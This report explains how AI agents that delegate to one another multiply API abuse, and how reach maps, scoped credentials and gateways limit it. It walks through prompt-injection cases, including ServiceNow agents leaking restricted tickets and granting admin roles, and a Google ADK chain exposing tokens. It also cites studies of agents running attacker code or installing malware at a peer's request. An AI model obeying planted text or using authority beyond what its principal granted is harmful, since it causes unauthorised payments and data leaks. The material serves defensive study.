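# API abuse through delegation between AI agents: how it multiplies, and how to limit it

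## What happens when one agent asks another to call an API

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, chooses a software tool, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or gives up. Many of these tools are application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or an action from another. Each request is an API call. An agent can also delegate, which means handing part of its task to another agent along with the authority to carry it out. The agent that takes the user's task and divides it up is the coordinator, and the agents that act on its instructions are sub-agents. The delegation chain is the sequence from the user through each agent to the API.

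People build such chains for ordinary engineering reasons. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the cloud data company Eon that started as a single agent and grew into a router for about twenty specialists. Some specialists had to run as separate services, one of them partly because it held production credentials that the main assistant should not have. The assistant can still ask that specialist to use them, so a list of the assistant's own credentials no longer shows everything it can cause to happen.

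API abuse here means calls that the credentials permit but the person in charge did not authorise. Calls can be unauthorised because of their type, target, number or cost. The definition does not depend on intent, because a fraudster's planted instruction, a misread sentence and a loop that fails to end can all produce the same unauthorised refund.

### A refund request

The rest of this report uses one example. A manager at a company with 10,000 customers authorises refunds of up to $50 each for 40 named customers, at most $2,000 in total, and wants each of them to get an email about the refund. She gives this task to a coordinator agent, which can delegate work to three sub-agents.

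| Agent | What its credentials permit | What the manager's task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | No API calls at all | Dividing up the work |
| Records agent | Reading customer files, including text that customers wrote | The files of 40 customers |
| Billing agent | Refunding any of 10,000 customers, up to $500 each | 40 refunds of at most $50 |
| Mail agent | Writing to any address | 40 emails to known addresses |

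The billing agent's credentials cover $5 million in refunds, which is 2,500 times what the manager approved.

### How text becomes a call

Suppose the coordinator sends the billing agent a message asking it to refund 40 listed people, no more than $50 each. The billing agent's model can only produce text, so a program around it, the host, makes the API calls. The host gives the model a description of each available tool and its parameters. The model writes a structured request that names the refund tool and fills in a customer number and an amount. The host then makes the call and returns the result to the model as more text before its next step.

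The host uses a credential when it makes the call. The credential may be an access token, which shows the API what its holder may do. A token's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers. The billing agent uses a service account, an identity that belongs to the program and not to any person. The API checks only that account and nothing further up the chain. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who asked, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate parties. They call each party whose authority or accountability matters to the call a principal. In the refund example, the manager is the principal whose wishes count, but the billing API receives no information about her.

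Much of this traffic now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Surapani's review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the host's client software requests a list of tools from a server, then sends a call containing a tool's name and its arguments. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them based on its own understanding of the prompt and context.

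Under that specification, when a tool reports a failure, such as a date in the wrong format, the client should pass the error to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and try again. This makes agents much more useful, but it is also one way a loop of repeated calls can start. The version of the specification that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July 2026 has a stateless core, meaning that the protocol keeps no session between requests and each request carries its own credentials. A server can therefore check a single refund request as it arrives, but it needs its own record to detect that the request is the forty-first.

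### What passes between the agents

MCP covers the step from an agent to a tool. For the step from one agent to another there is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached a stable version 1.0 in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects:

- an agent card, which describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate;
- a task, which has an identifier and a state such as working, completed or failed;
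- a message, made of text, files, links or structured data;
- an artifact, which is whatever the task produced.

The calling agent does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A coordinator that delegates a refund to a billing agent over A2A learns that the task is working and later that it completed. The protocol does not cover how many API calls the billing agent made.

Under the A2A project's guidance for businesses, the client should obtain its token or key outside the protocol and send it in the headers of each web request, separate from the message. The receiving server must authenticate every request. This lets the billing agent identify the program that is calling, but not the person it is calling for. Schifter found no dedicated place in the protocol for that person's identity, so by default the remote agent answers as a service. Her team got around this by writing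 the user's name into a field meant for grouping conversations, and the remote agent now reads data with that user's own token. She warns against copying this casually, because it works only when one company runs both agents, as Eon does, and version 1.0 of the protocol discourages clients from inventing values for that field unless they know how the server will treat them.

A2A also allows extensions, and a team could put the manager's name in one. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) repeats the A2A guide's instruction to treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input. The receiving side therefore still needs some way to verify the name.

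Version 1.0 does let a sub-agent that lacks authority pause the task, explain what it needs, and wait for a credential or a human approval. Ghumare notes that a coordinator can pass such a request up to whoever gave it the task. Pausing doesn't grant any authority by itself. The credential should arrive by a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read a credential sent in the messages.

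None of this carries the manager's limit in a form that software enforces by default. The coordinator's message states the limit as text ("at most $50, these 40 people"), but the billing agent's call to the API includes only a customer number and an amount. Whether that amount respects the limit depends on what the model did between reading the message and making the call.

### Three ways to the same bad refund

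The records agent reads files that contain text customers wrote. Suppose one complaint includes a line that looks like an instruction from the finance department to send the maximum refund to a different account. If an agent treats that line as an instruction, this is prompt injection. It works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The customer needs no password and no access to any of the agents. The records agent may include the line in its summary and the coordinator may pass it on, so the billing agent receives it from a source it normally obeys. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way around authorisation because content from a tool is treated as if it had the authority of the human at the top of the chain.

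Delegated calls can go wrong without an attacker. The coordinator might shorten the manager's request and drop the $50, and the billing agent might then find a customer's claim for $180 and pay it. Schifter reports a less obvious failure from production, in which errors from a remote agent often arrived without text. The framework dropped these empty events, and the coordinator, having received nothing, answered from whatever it already had. A refund coordinator with this fault could tell the manager that all 40 payments went through when the billing agent had failed on half of them. She might then reasonably ask for the payments again.

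Loops come from the same kind of ordinary fault. One of Eon's agents, which diagnosed problems, sat behind a network gateway that dropped any request after sixty seconds, so longer jobs failed on every retry until the turn budget ran out. If a billing agent had paid a customer before the connection dropped, each retry could have paid the customer again.

It is practical to treat these together because one rule can stop all three. Allowing each listed customer only one refund of at most $50 would block the planted instruction, the $180 claim and the second payment, and nobody would have to work out which was happening.

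### The confused deputy

This problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX. To allow this, the engineers had given it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX, including the company's billing records. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one day a user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

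Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and they all fail. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access there. Banning the billing file's name would protect only that file, and somebody would have to extend the ban for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it, and became wrong when someone else later gave the compiler its licence.

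Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sets of authority, the user's and its own, with no way to specify which one applied to a given write. A confused deputy is a program like this, with legitimate authority that someone who lacks it can get the program to use for them. The engineers let the compiler switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

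The billing agent is in the compiler's position. Its service account corresponds to the home files license, and a customer number in the coordinator's message corresponds to the file name. When a request comes for a $500 payment to a customer who is not on the list, the API confirms that the service account may make the payment and sends the money. It never checks the manager's authority, which was limited to $50 and the 40 names on the list. Similarly, MCP currently advises tool designers that an identifier such as a shopping-basket number "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check the caller's authority over it on every call.

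Authority is harder to control in an agent than in the compiler. The compiler followed fixed code, so an engineer could at least mark which authority each write should use. A language model picks its target after reading text from several parties, some of them possibly hostile, so giving it two separate authorities helps little if it also chooses which one to use.

### What delegation changes

The coordinator in the example holds no credentials, and an ordinary access review would pass it as harmless. Its reach, meaning everything it can cause to happen directly or by instructing other agents, includes $5 million in refunds. It also includes combinations that no sub-agent has alone. The records agent can read a customer's file but can't send it anywhere, and the mail agent can write to any address but has no files. Someone who controls the coordinator's instructions can have the file read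 and then mailed out. An article on delegation from O'Reilly describes the same pattern inside companies, where every step looks acceptable and the final movement of data exceeds what anyone approved. (Its author is developing a protocol for delegated authority, so has an interest in the gap, though the pattern follows from the permissions alone.)

The number of calls grows as well. Even without errors, the manager's one request causes 40 reads, 40 refunds and 40 emails, or 120 API calls, on top of the messages among the agents. If the billing agent repeats each $50 refund until the account's $500 limit stops it, each customer gets ten payments. This comes to 400 refund calls and $20,000, with each payment going to someone on the manager's list in an amount she approved.

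The billing API records each of those payments under the billing agent's service account, whether the manager ordered the refund, a customer's planted text caused it, or another department's coordinator requested it. O'Reilly describes this problem for agents that share a service account, whose actions all look the same in the logs. In the refund example, a single agent with several clients is enough to create it. An investigator can establish that the billing agent paid, but it may be impossible to find out who asked for the payment unless something recorded that at the time.

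### Instructions and enforced limits

The easiest precaution is to tell the billing agent in its standing instructions never to refund more than $50, and to refund only customers on the list. This will probably work most of the time. The security company Quarkslab showed how it can fail in a small demonstration with a medical assistant that had a tool for fetching a patient's history by number. With no rule in its instructions, the assistant gave a logged-in patient someone else's records on request. After the testers added an instruction to fetch only the logged-in patient's records, the same request failed. But when they gave the assistant a web page containing a hidden instruction, the assistant again disclosed the other patient's records.

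The hidden instruction stopped working once the tool compared the requested patient number with the current session's user before fetching anything, and refused if they differed. This check worked even with the original, weaker instructions to the model back in place. Quarkslab also gives a shorter fix, in which the tool takes the patient number from the session instead of accepting it as a parameter, so the model can't supply a wrong one.

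This is one home-made application on a model from March 2024, and a current model might well ignore that web page. But the result doesn't depend much on the model's weakness. A model weighs an instruction against all the other text it reads, and better training changes how likely it is to follow the instruction. The tool compares two numbers, and no wording in a web page can change the outcome.

A gateway applies the same idea to a whole set of agents. It is software outside the model that calls must pass through, and it can refuse them. If it has the manager's 40 customer numbers and $50 limit, it can check the fields of every refund call against both. Injected text may still lead the billing agent to request a $500 refund, but the gateway will refuse it. MCP's 2026 version makes this check a little easier because a server can mark certain parameters for the client to copy into the request's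 headers, where an intermediary can read them without opening the body. The same specification requires servers to implement access controls and limit the rate of calls, but only recommends that a human be able to deny a call. Someone still has to add the manager's $50 limit to the gateway, because the specification doesn't supply it.

The gateway can only limit calls that pass through it. If the billing agent's host keeps its own copy of the credential, the host can bypass the gateway and call the API directly. To enforce the $2,000 total, the gateway also has to store a running count, a simple form of budget, under some identifier for the manager's request. And it can only check what appears in the fields. It can't determine whether a customer deserves her $50, or whether an email to a permitted address contains another customer's file, so the models still need careful instructions.

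The list of 40 names needs protection too. If the coordinator supplies it to the gateway, text that misleads the coordinator can cause it to add a forty-first name, and the gateway will enforce the altered list. The manager has to send the list to the gateway by a route where no agent can change it.

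## Mapping what each agent can reach through others

Deciding where to put a gateway requires knowing which agents can cause which calls. A reach map shows this. It is a diagram of the agents and the calls each one's credentials permit, with arrows showing which agents can instruct or influence others. A list of credentials isn't enough, as the refund coordinator shows. For a system as small as the refund example, the map fits on a sheet of paper.

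### Drawing the map

1. List every agent and, next to it, the calls its credentials permit, with any limit that the API itself enforces.
2. List every place where an agent reads text that an outsider, or an employee without the relevant authority, could have written. Customer files, web pages, support tickets and error messages from other companies' servers all count.
3. Draw an arrow from one agent to another wherever text from the one can end up in front of the other's model. Instructions count, and so do returned results and anything an agent writes in a shared place that another agent later reads.
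4. Start at one agent and follow the arrows as far as they go. Its reach is its own calls plus the calls of every agent along the way. Repeat for each agent.
5. Mark every path that runs from untrusted text to a consequential call, meaning one that moves money, sends data outside, changes permissions or can't be undone.

Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping an inventory that records, roughly, the tools each agent can call, the data sources that can influence it, the sub-agents it can create, and the principal accountable for it. Such an inventory will miss any agent nobody registered, such as a script that runs on one employee's own access. They expect heavy paperwork to produce more of these hidden agents, so they would make registering an agent easier than avoiding it.

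The easiest mistake in drawing the map is to include arrows only for authority. In the refund system, authority runs from the manager to the coordinator to the billing agent, but information also runs back up. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) treats a multi-agent system as a directed graph and separates the content an agent returns from the status reports and error messages that come with it. A coordinator uses those reports to decide which agent to call next, so whoever can shape a report has some control over the next call.

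If S(a) is the set of calls that agent a's own credentials permit, then the reach R(a) in step 4 is the union of S(b) for every agent b that you can get to from a by following the arrows, including a itself. You can compute it by hand by starting a list with a, repeatedly adding every agent that an arrow leads to from an agent already on the list, and stopping when a round adds no new agents. R(a) is then the union of S(b) for every agent b on the list.

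This gives an upper bound, since it assumes that an agent that can influence another controls it completely. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) is more exact because it draws separate graphs for who can send messages, who can authorise an action such as a payment, and who can request it. An arrow in the message graph doesn't give the sender the right to approve anything. If the billing API required the manager's own signature on each refund, planted text could still reach the billing agent, but it couldn't produce the signature. So a path on the reach map is open if nothing checks the call, or if an agent on the path can satisfy the check by itself.

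### The refund system on paper

The refund system has six arrows between agents, one from the coordinator to each sub-agent and one back from each. Customers' text enters at the records agent. There is a less obvious entrance at the mail agent, which has no inbox but may receive an explanation when a recipient's server rejects a message, and whoever runs that server chooses the wording. (The example isn't far-fetched. Google built a demonstration of agent defences around a customer-support agent that can issue refunds, and describes support agents handling order returns as a common pattern.)

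| Agent | Calls its own credentials permit | Reach through instructions only | Reach once returned results count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | None | Read files, refund, email | Read files, refund, email |
| Records agent | Read files | Read files | Read files, refund, email |
| Billing agent | Refund | Refund | Read files, refund, email |
| Mail agent | Email | Email | Read files, refund, email |

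Counting only instructions, there are six pairings of an agent with a kind of call it can cause. Including the three return arrows raises the total to twelve and changes the importance of the records agent most. A customer's complaint can pass through that agent to the coordinator and then to the billing agent, causing a refund, yet a reviewer would probably approve the records agent quickly because it can only read. The manager granted authority for $2,000, but the limit on this path is the billing account's nominal ceiling of $5 million.

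It also helps to flag any agent that can both read private data and send data outside, whether directly or through other agents, because it could combine the two to mail out a private file.

The map should record shared totals separately, because no single path shows them. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing risks between agents in businesses, uses the example of a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each credit is within the issuing agent's limit, but together they exceed the company's cap. If the refund company added a retention agent that could also credit each customer $500, the ceiling would double to $10 million without any change to the billing agent's credentials.

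The company can weaken an arrow on this map or narrow the permissions at the end of it. To weaken an arrow, it could have the records agent return only a customer number and an amount, with ordinary code rejecting anything else. This would keep sentences from getting through, though a wrong amount still could. To narrow permissions, it could let the billing agent pay only the 40 listed customers, and at most $50 each, so that no path to a refund could pay out more than $2,000.

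### What one more arrow can do

Suppose the same company runs a public chat desk with five agents that can all instruct one another. They have no credentials for money or customer files, and they read messages from anyone online. A developer lets one of them ask the refund coordinator whether a refund has gone out.

That arrow gives all five chat agents a path to customer files, refunds and emails, which adds 15 new pairs of agent and call. An arrow from one agent to another gives the sender, and every agent upstream of it, access to everything the receiver can reach. The coordinator's answer also creates an arrow in the opposite direction, which could carry a customer's file into a stranger's chat window. The developer wanted a status check, and a review of that feature alone would find very little wrong with it.

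Arrows can also appear without anyone writing code. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent's possible actions grow when someone connects a new tool or a tool server changes its descriptions, and they would require fresh approval for both. Agents can also open channels themselves on a large scale. *The Troy Moment* (2026), summarising public investigations of the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, describes agents that shared techniques and coordinated through channels nobody had intended.

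### A ceiling is not an expected loss

The $5 million is what the billing account could pay out if every possible refund went wrong and nobody noticed. The expected loss also depends on how often something goes wrong and how much money is lost each time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company handles 20,000 complaints a year and one in 10,000 contains planted text that succeeds in getting its author a $500 refund. The expected loss is then $1,000 a year, while the $5 million maximum is 5,000 times as high.

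For each run, Ma and colleagues separately record whether the workflow contains an interaction where the failure could happen, whether it did happen, whether it reached a final decision or an outside party, and whether something stopped it earlier. A reach map covers only whether the interaction exists.

The $1,000 estimate is not enough on its own, because it treats failures as independent, and with language models they may not be. Text that misleads a model once will often mislead it again, and people can copy that text, so a year's worth of bad refunds might arrive in one afternoon. The expected loss is useful for deciding which path to fix first, and the ceiling for deciding whether to keep the path.

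### ServiceNow: arrows that came with the defaults

In November 2025, The Hacker News reported that AI agents in Now Assist, part of ServiceNow's business software, could recruit each other for help with a task even if nobody had put them in a workflow together. The finding came from AppOmni, which sells security monitoring for this kind of software.

This required a language model that supported discovery of other agents, membership of the same team, and a setting that made each agent discoverable. All three were in place by default. When a customer published agents to the same chat channel, the platform put them in one team and made them discoverable. AppOmni says customers often don't realise that their agents have been grouped.

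Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used that account to put an instruction in a ticket's description. When the administrator had the agents work on the ticket, they read a restricted ticket and copied its contents into the low-privileged user's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to a user, and found that agents could send information out by email if the customer had enabled it.

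The Now Assist agents act with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction unless a customer configures them otherwise. This made them confused deputies, carrying out the ticket author's request with the administrator's authority. On a reach map, the ticket appears at both ends of the path because the attacker writes the instruction in it and later reads the stolen text there.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risk, so the remedies are up to the customer. AppOmni says the possible impact depends on the tools that the agents in a team have, which determine their reach. It recommends separate teams that each contain only the agents for a particular task, which removes the arrow between the agent that reads tickets and the agent that edits records. It also recommends supervised execution, where a person reviews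 each action by a powerful tool, and says the attacks succeed only where tools run without this review. AppOmni sells a monitoring product, but customers can check all of these settings without it.

### Google's Agent Development Kit: a comment as an arrow

A more surprising connection existed in the public code repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how an agent open to the public could start another agent reserved for maintainers, the people trusted to manage the code. Pillar Security, where Lisichkin works, published the account on 3 August.

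The public agent sorted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that anyone can submit. It could view, label and comment on them. The restricted agent started only when someone with standing in the project, such as a collaborator, addressed it in a comment. But the public agent posted through an ordinary user account, adk-bot, which had collaborator status. If text in a pull request led the public agent to write a suitable comment, the restricted agent would start. Lisichkin writes in *I'll just call you*, his abstract for the security conference DEF CON 34, that the impact at first looked "almost boring", because an attacker could only make an agent post comments.

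The restricted agent held a token that could write to issues and pull requests but not push code. Nobody had limited the agent's built-in tools, so it could also run system commands and obtain the token. According to Lisichkin, an attacker with that token could edit other people's comments, submit a favourable review from the automation account, dismiss a request for human review and change the labels. Together, these calls could make a malicious code change look properly reviewed.

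Over the following weekend, the repository gained two more automated workflows with a similar fault. One analysed issues that outsiders opened and posted comments as adk-bot. The other wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted account, such as adk-bot, requested it in a comment. This time the exposed credentials included the bot's long-lived token, a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud service account. A filter meant to restrict the agent to two command-line programs failed to contain it because one of them could start other programs.

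Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The vulnerable workflows were real, but Lisichkin demonstrated the attack in a copy that Pillar had set up, and his account doesn't report anyone using the whole chain against Google. (Another researcher had already got the public agent in the real repository to post chosen text, so the opening step wasn't hypothetical.)

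Google accepted the first report in June 2026 and hardened the repository, but declined to pay a reward because a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change. The workflows in the later report were gone by 2 July, and Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. Google considered the later report's impact reduced because code goes through another internal import and review step before it enters Google's codebase. It also confirmed that the exposed service-account key gave access to services including Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, in a project dedicated to managing GitHub.

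Pillar's claim about reach and Google's claim about impact can both be true. The path to the restricted agent was open, and there were human checks between that agent and a release. But a forged review is an attempt to get a person to approve the change, so it seems risky to count that person as a fully independent check. The collaborator check was weaker still, because an agent that read public text could satisfy it. Lisichkin advises giving agents their own narrow identities instead of user accounts, and separating privilege levels with a control that injected text can't forge. If an agent has permission to post comments, the map should connect it to every program that comments can start.

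### Do agents obey other agents more readily than people?

The map assumes an agent acts on what another agent sends it. Two 2025 papers found that models did so to an alarming degree, though the models they tested are now old.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, though Crew AI ran only with the OpenAI models. The user made a harmless request, such as opening a web page, and the page contained text disguised as a status message. A sub-agent reported this to its coordinator, which treated it as genuine and had another agent run the attacker's code. The researchers ran each variant ten times. The attack succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and its type of coordinator, while ordinary injected instructions succeeded 0% to 1% of the time where the researchers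 measured them. In one run the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, so the file-reading agent wrote one and the execution agent ran it.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested whether 18 models with command-line access could be made to install malware. Seventeen did so when the instruction came directly from the user, 15 when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. A model was counted if it installed the malware at least once across six prompts with up to three runs each, so the result for agents doesn't mean that every attempt worked.

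The comparison also changed more than the sender. The receiving agent's only job was to carry out the calling agent's instructions, and it got the peer's command without the persuasive text used elsewhere. It might have obeyed because of that job as much as because of any special trust in other AIs.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Wang and Mannby tested newer models in the coding products Claude Code and Codex. They put a genuine record and one or more forged ones in a store of files, then asked a question that the genuine record answered. The coordinator either searched the files itself or had to rely on a sub-agent. The table gives the number of facts, out of 180, for which each arrangement adopted the forged answer.

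| Product, coordinator and weaker sub-agent | Forgery | Coordinator alone | Weaker model alone | Coordinator with weaker sub-agent | Coordinator with equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | Expert's note claiming a misreading | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | Five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | Expert's note claiming a misreading | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
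| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | Five forged documents | 99 | Not tested | 122 | Not tested |

Delegation alone doesn't seem to cause the errors, because an equally strong sub-agent added almost none. Errors rose when a weaker model read the evidence for a stronger one. In Claude Code, with five forged documents, the coordinator noticed the forgery's missing provenance in all 180 runs when it read the files itself. When a weaker sub-agent read them, its summary mentioned the missing provenance in only 96 runs. The coordinator still adopted the forged answer in 21 of those 96, so passing on the warning helped but didn't always prevent the error.

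Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent, which is somewhat stronger than their results support. With the five documents, the Claude Code system failed on 75 facts, compared with 136 for the weaker model alone, so the coordinator added some protection. Codex's coordinator also failed on more than half of the facts with that forgery when it did not delegate. The experiment measured wrong answers to questions about fictional events, so it doesn't provide a rate of unauthorised API calls.

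In one control experiment, models received the same forged report, word for word, either as a sub-agent's result or as a message from a peer. They adopted it in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 when it came as a peer's message. Whether the text arrives as the answer to a question the coordinator asked seems to matter more than whether another AI wrote it. Explicit instructions planted in the files failed wherever they were tested.

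An agent's status may also affect what other agents can get it to do. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent made unsafe requests of another, and agents in the lower-status role complied more often.

*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents, including GPT-6 models and Claude Opus, on an audit judgement about one fictional client. Almost every agent yielded when a peer challenged it. The agents moved in the same directions as when a superior challenged them, and in several settings they moved as far. The test had no correct answer, so it measured how far the agents moved, not whether they were wrong to move.

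*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) provides evidence against any general rule that models trust each other most. It gave four models yes-or-no questions along with answers attributed to friends, human experts or other language models, and the four gave more weight to human experts than to other models. However, the study tested answering questions, which is different from carrying out commands.

Splitting up a task can weaken refusals even when trust between agents isn't a factor. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) took 80 tasks that had already produced unsafe outcomes and had a GPT-5 coordinator delegate them to a Claude 4.5 Sonnet agent operating a computer. The coordinator blocked 5 of the 80 when it delegated at most two steps at a time, and 15 when it had to hand over the whole task at once, apparently because it then had to write out the full plan. A sub-agent sees even less of the plan.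 *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) therefore scores a sub-agent's response against the original harmful task, so carrying out a harmless-sounding piece still counts as full execution.

These experiments give good reason to draw the return arrows, since a coordinator may accept content from its own sub-agent that it would have questioned in the original file. They don't establish that agents obey peers more readily than users.

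### Would a more robust model remove the problem?

The map may be only a temporary measure if models keep improving. Planted instructions failed in every test by Wang and Mannby. A model that fails a tenth as often cuts the expected loss by about nine-tenths, with no redesign and no loss of useful automation.

But lowering the failure rate doesn't reduce what an agent can reach, which determines how much damage a failure can do. Attackers can also keep trying. If planted text works once in 1,000 attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Upgrading the coordinator may not help much if a cheaper sub-agent still reads the customer files. A better defence against planted text also does nothing about a customer's honest but mistaken claim for $180.

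Lupinacci and colleagues ran a small test of how a model's tools affect what a peer agent can make it do. They took three of the models that had installed malware for a peer and replaced their command line with a tool for checking network connections. The models no longer carried out the peer's command, because they passed only the network address to the tool. When given a different tool with an option for running other programs, all three carried out the command again. Harmful commands still got through the network-checking tool when they came directly from a user or a document, so the code inside a tool also has to check its input.

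A better model makes a bad refund less likely at the refund company. But if one successful attack lets the attacker use everything the billing agent can do, the company could still lose up to $5 million with the present credentials. If the agent could pay only the 40 listed customers $50 each, the company would lose at most $2,000.

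## Estimating how many calls one request can cause

A reach map shows which calls a request can lead to, but not how many. The manager's refund request needs 120 API calls, or 480 if the billing agent repeats every refund up to the account's $500 limit. The amplification factor expresses this as a ratio: the calls, tokens or cost that a request causes, divided by a stated baseline. (Tokens in this sense are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the number of them.)

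### Choosing the baseline

The repeated refunds have an amplification factor of 4 if you count all calls (480 instead of 120), and 10 if you count only the billing agent's refund calls (400 instead of 40). Both figures are correct, so a factor is only useful if you also state what was counted and the baseline.

Delegation adds cost even when no one is attacking the system. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle information when they serve several users, compares three designs. The calls that ran the agents cost $117.63 with a single agent, $327.18 with a decentralised group and $711.61 with a central coordinator, about six times the single-agent cost.

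*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but the two groups handled different types of query, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. The natural baseline for estimating what faults or attacks add is the same task on the same system without either.

### The worst case

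Suppose a coordinator starts five workers, each worker starts five specialists, and each specialist makes four API calls. If everything works the first time, the specialists make 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 calls. An agent's fan-out is the number of agents it starts in parallel, which is five at both levels here.

Now suppose anything that fails gets up to three attempts. The coordinator reruns a failed worker, a worker reruns a failed specialist, and the specialist's host repeats a failed call.

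| | Everything works the first time | Up to three attempts at every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Worker runs | 5 | 15 |
| Specialist runs | 25 | 225 |
| API calls | 100 | 2,700 |

Each of the 100 calls can happen 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. In general, the maximum is the product of the fan-outs at each level, the calls per agent at the bottom, and the attempts allowed at each layer:

N = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_d) × c × (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_k)

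Here f is the fan-out at each of d levels, c is the number of calls each bottom agent makes, and a is the number of attempts at each of k layers. Three attempts will look modest to an engineer who is responsible for only one layer. "Three retries" can also mean a first attempt and three more, so it's worth checking how each program counts. Four attempts at each layer would raise the maximum to 6,400.

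The 2,700 is an upper bound because it assumes that every failure comes as late as possible, after all the work underneath has finished. A specialist may complete its four calls and then lose its connection before reporting back, like the jobs that Eon's sixty-second gateway cut off. The worker will then restart it from the beginning.

A complete outage of the API would cause fewer calls. If each specialist gives up after trying its first call three times, and the layers above rerun that specialist as often as they can, the total is 675. If attempts fail at random one time in ten, the expected total is about 111, because a call rarely fails three times in a row.

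The bound holds only if software outside the model enforces the fan-out and the number of attempts. A coordinator that is only instructed to start five workers might start fifty. The calculation also leaves out any API calls the coordinator and workers make themselves, and the calls to the model provider that all the agents need to run.

Allowing repeats at only one layer lowers the maximum number of calls. For example, it falls from 2,700 to 300 if the specialist's host can attempt each call three times but no agent reruns another.

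### Trees without a fixed depth

Some systems don't fix the number of levels in advance. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a design in which each sub-agent has the same tools as its parent and the same ability to start more agents. Adding one more level to the example, again with five agents each and three attempts, would multiply the maximum by 15, to 40,500 calls.

*AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes a limit of three levels (parent, child and grandchild) to prevent unbounded recursion. This is sensible, but the example has only three levels and can still cause 2,700 calls. A system also needs a limit on the total number of agents or calls.

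The average size of such a tree can be far below its maximum. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) models agents that start other agents, some of which receive authority to act. If each agent with authority starts an average of R others with authority, and R is below one, the expected number of agents with authority, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). For example, if each agent with API access starts five helpers and one in ten of them receives access, R is 0.5 and the average tree has two agents with access. If one in five receives access, R is one and the average is infinite.

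This is a reason for a designer to let agents start many helpers but give credentials to only a few of them. But the result comes from a theoretical model in which all agents behave alike and independently, and Wang warns that a particular tree may be much larger than the average. A designer can use the average to plan capacity but still needs a hard limit for safety.

Agents can also delegate in a circle, so that a task never reaches the bottom of the tree. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack on two agents in the CrewAI framework, in which text on websites led each agent to hand work back to the other. The second agent delegated back while the first was still waiting for its answer, so the cycle reached the iteration limit and crashed the run, which stopped the service. The paper gives no amplification factor. In a framework that allowed such cycles, the agents might have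 continued until they reached some other limit.

### Overruns that users have reported

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects reports of runaway spending from public issue trackers. Its catalogue has 110 entries from 21 agent projects, dated 2023 to 2026. Of these, 63 are confirmed overruns, 28 are weaknesses that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and five are borderline cases.

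Khan attributes 27 entries to retry loops and 11 to delegation fan-out. Both counts come from the full set of 110 entries, so they may include some that describe a missing feature but no loss.

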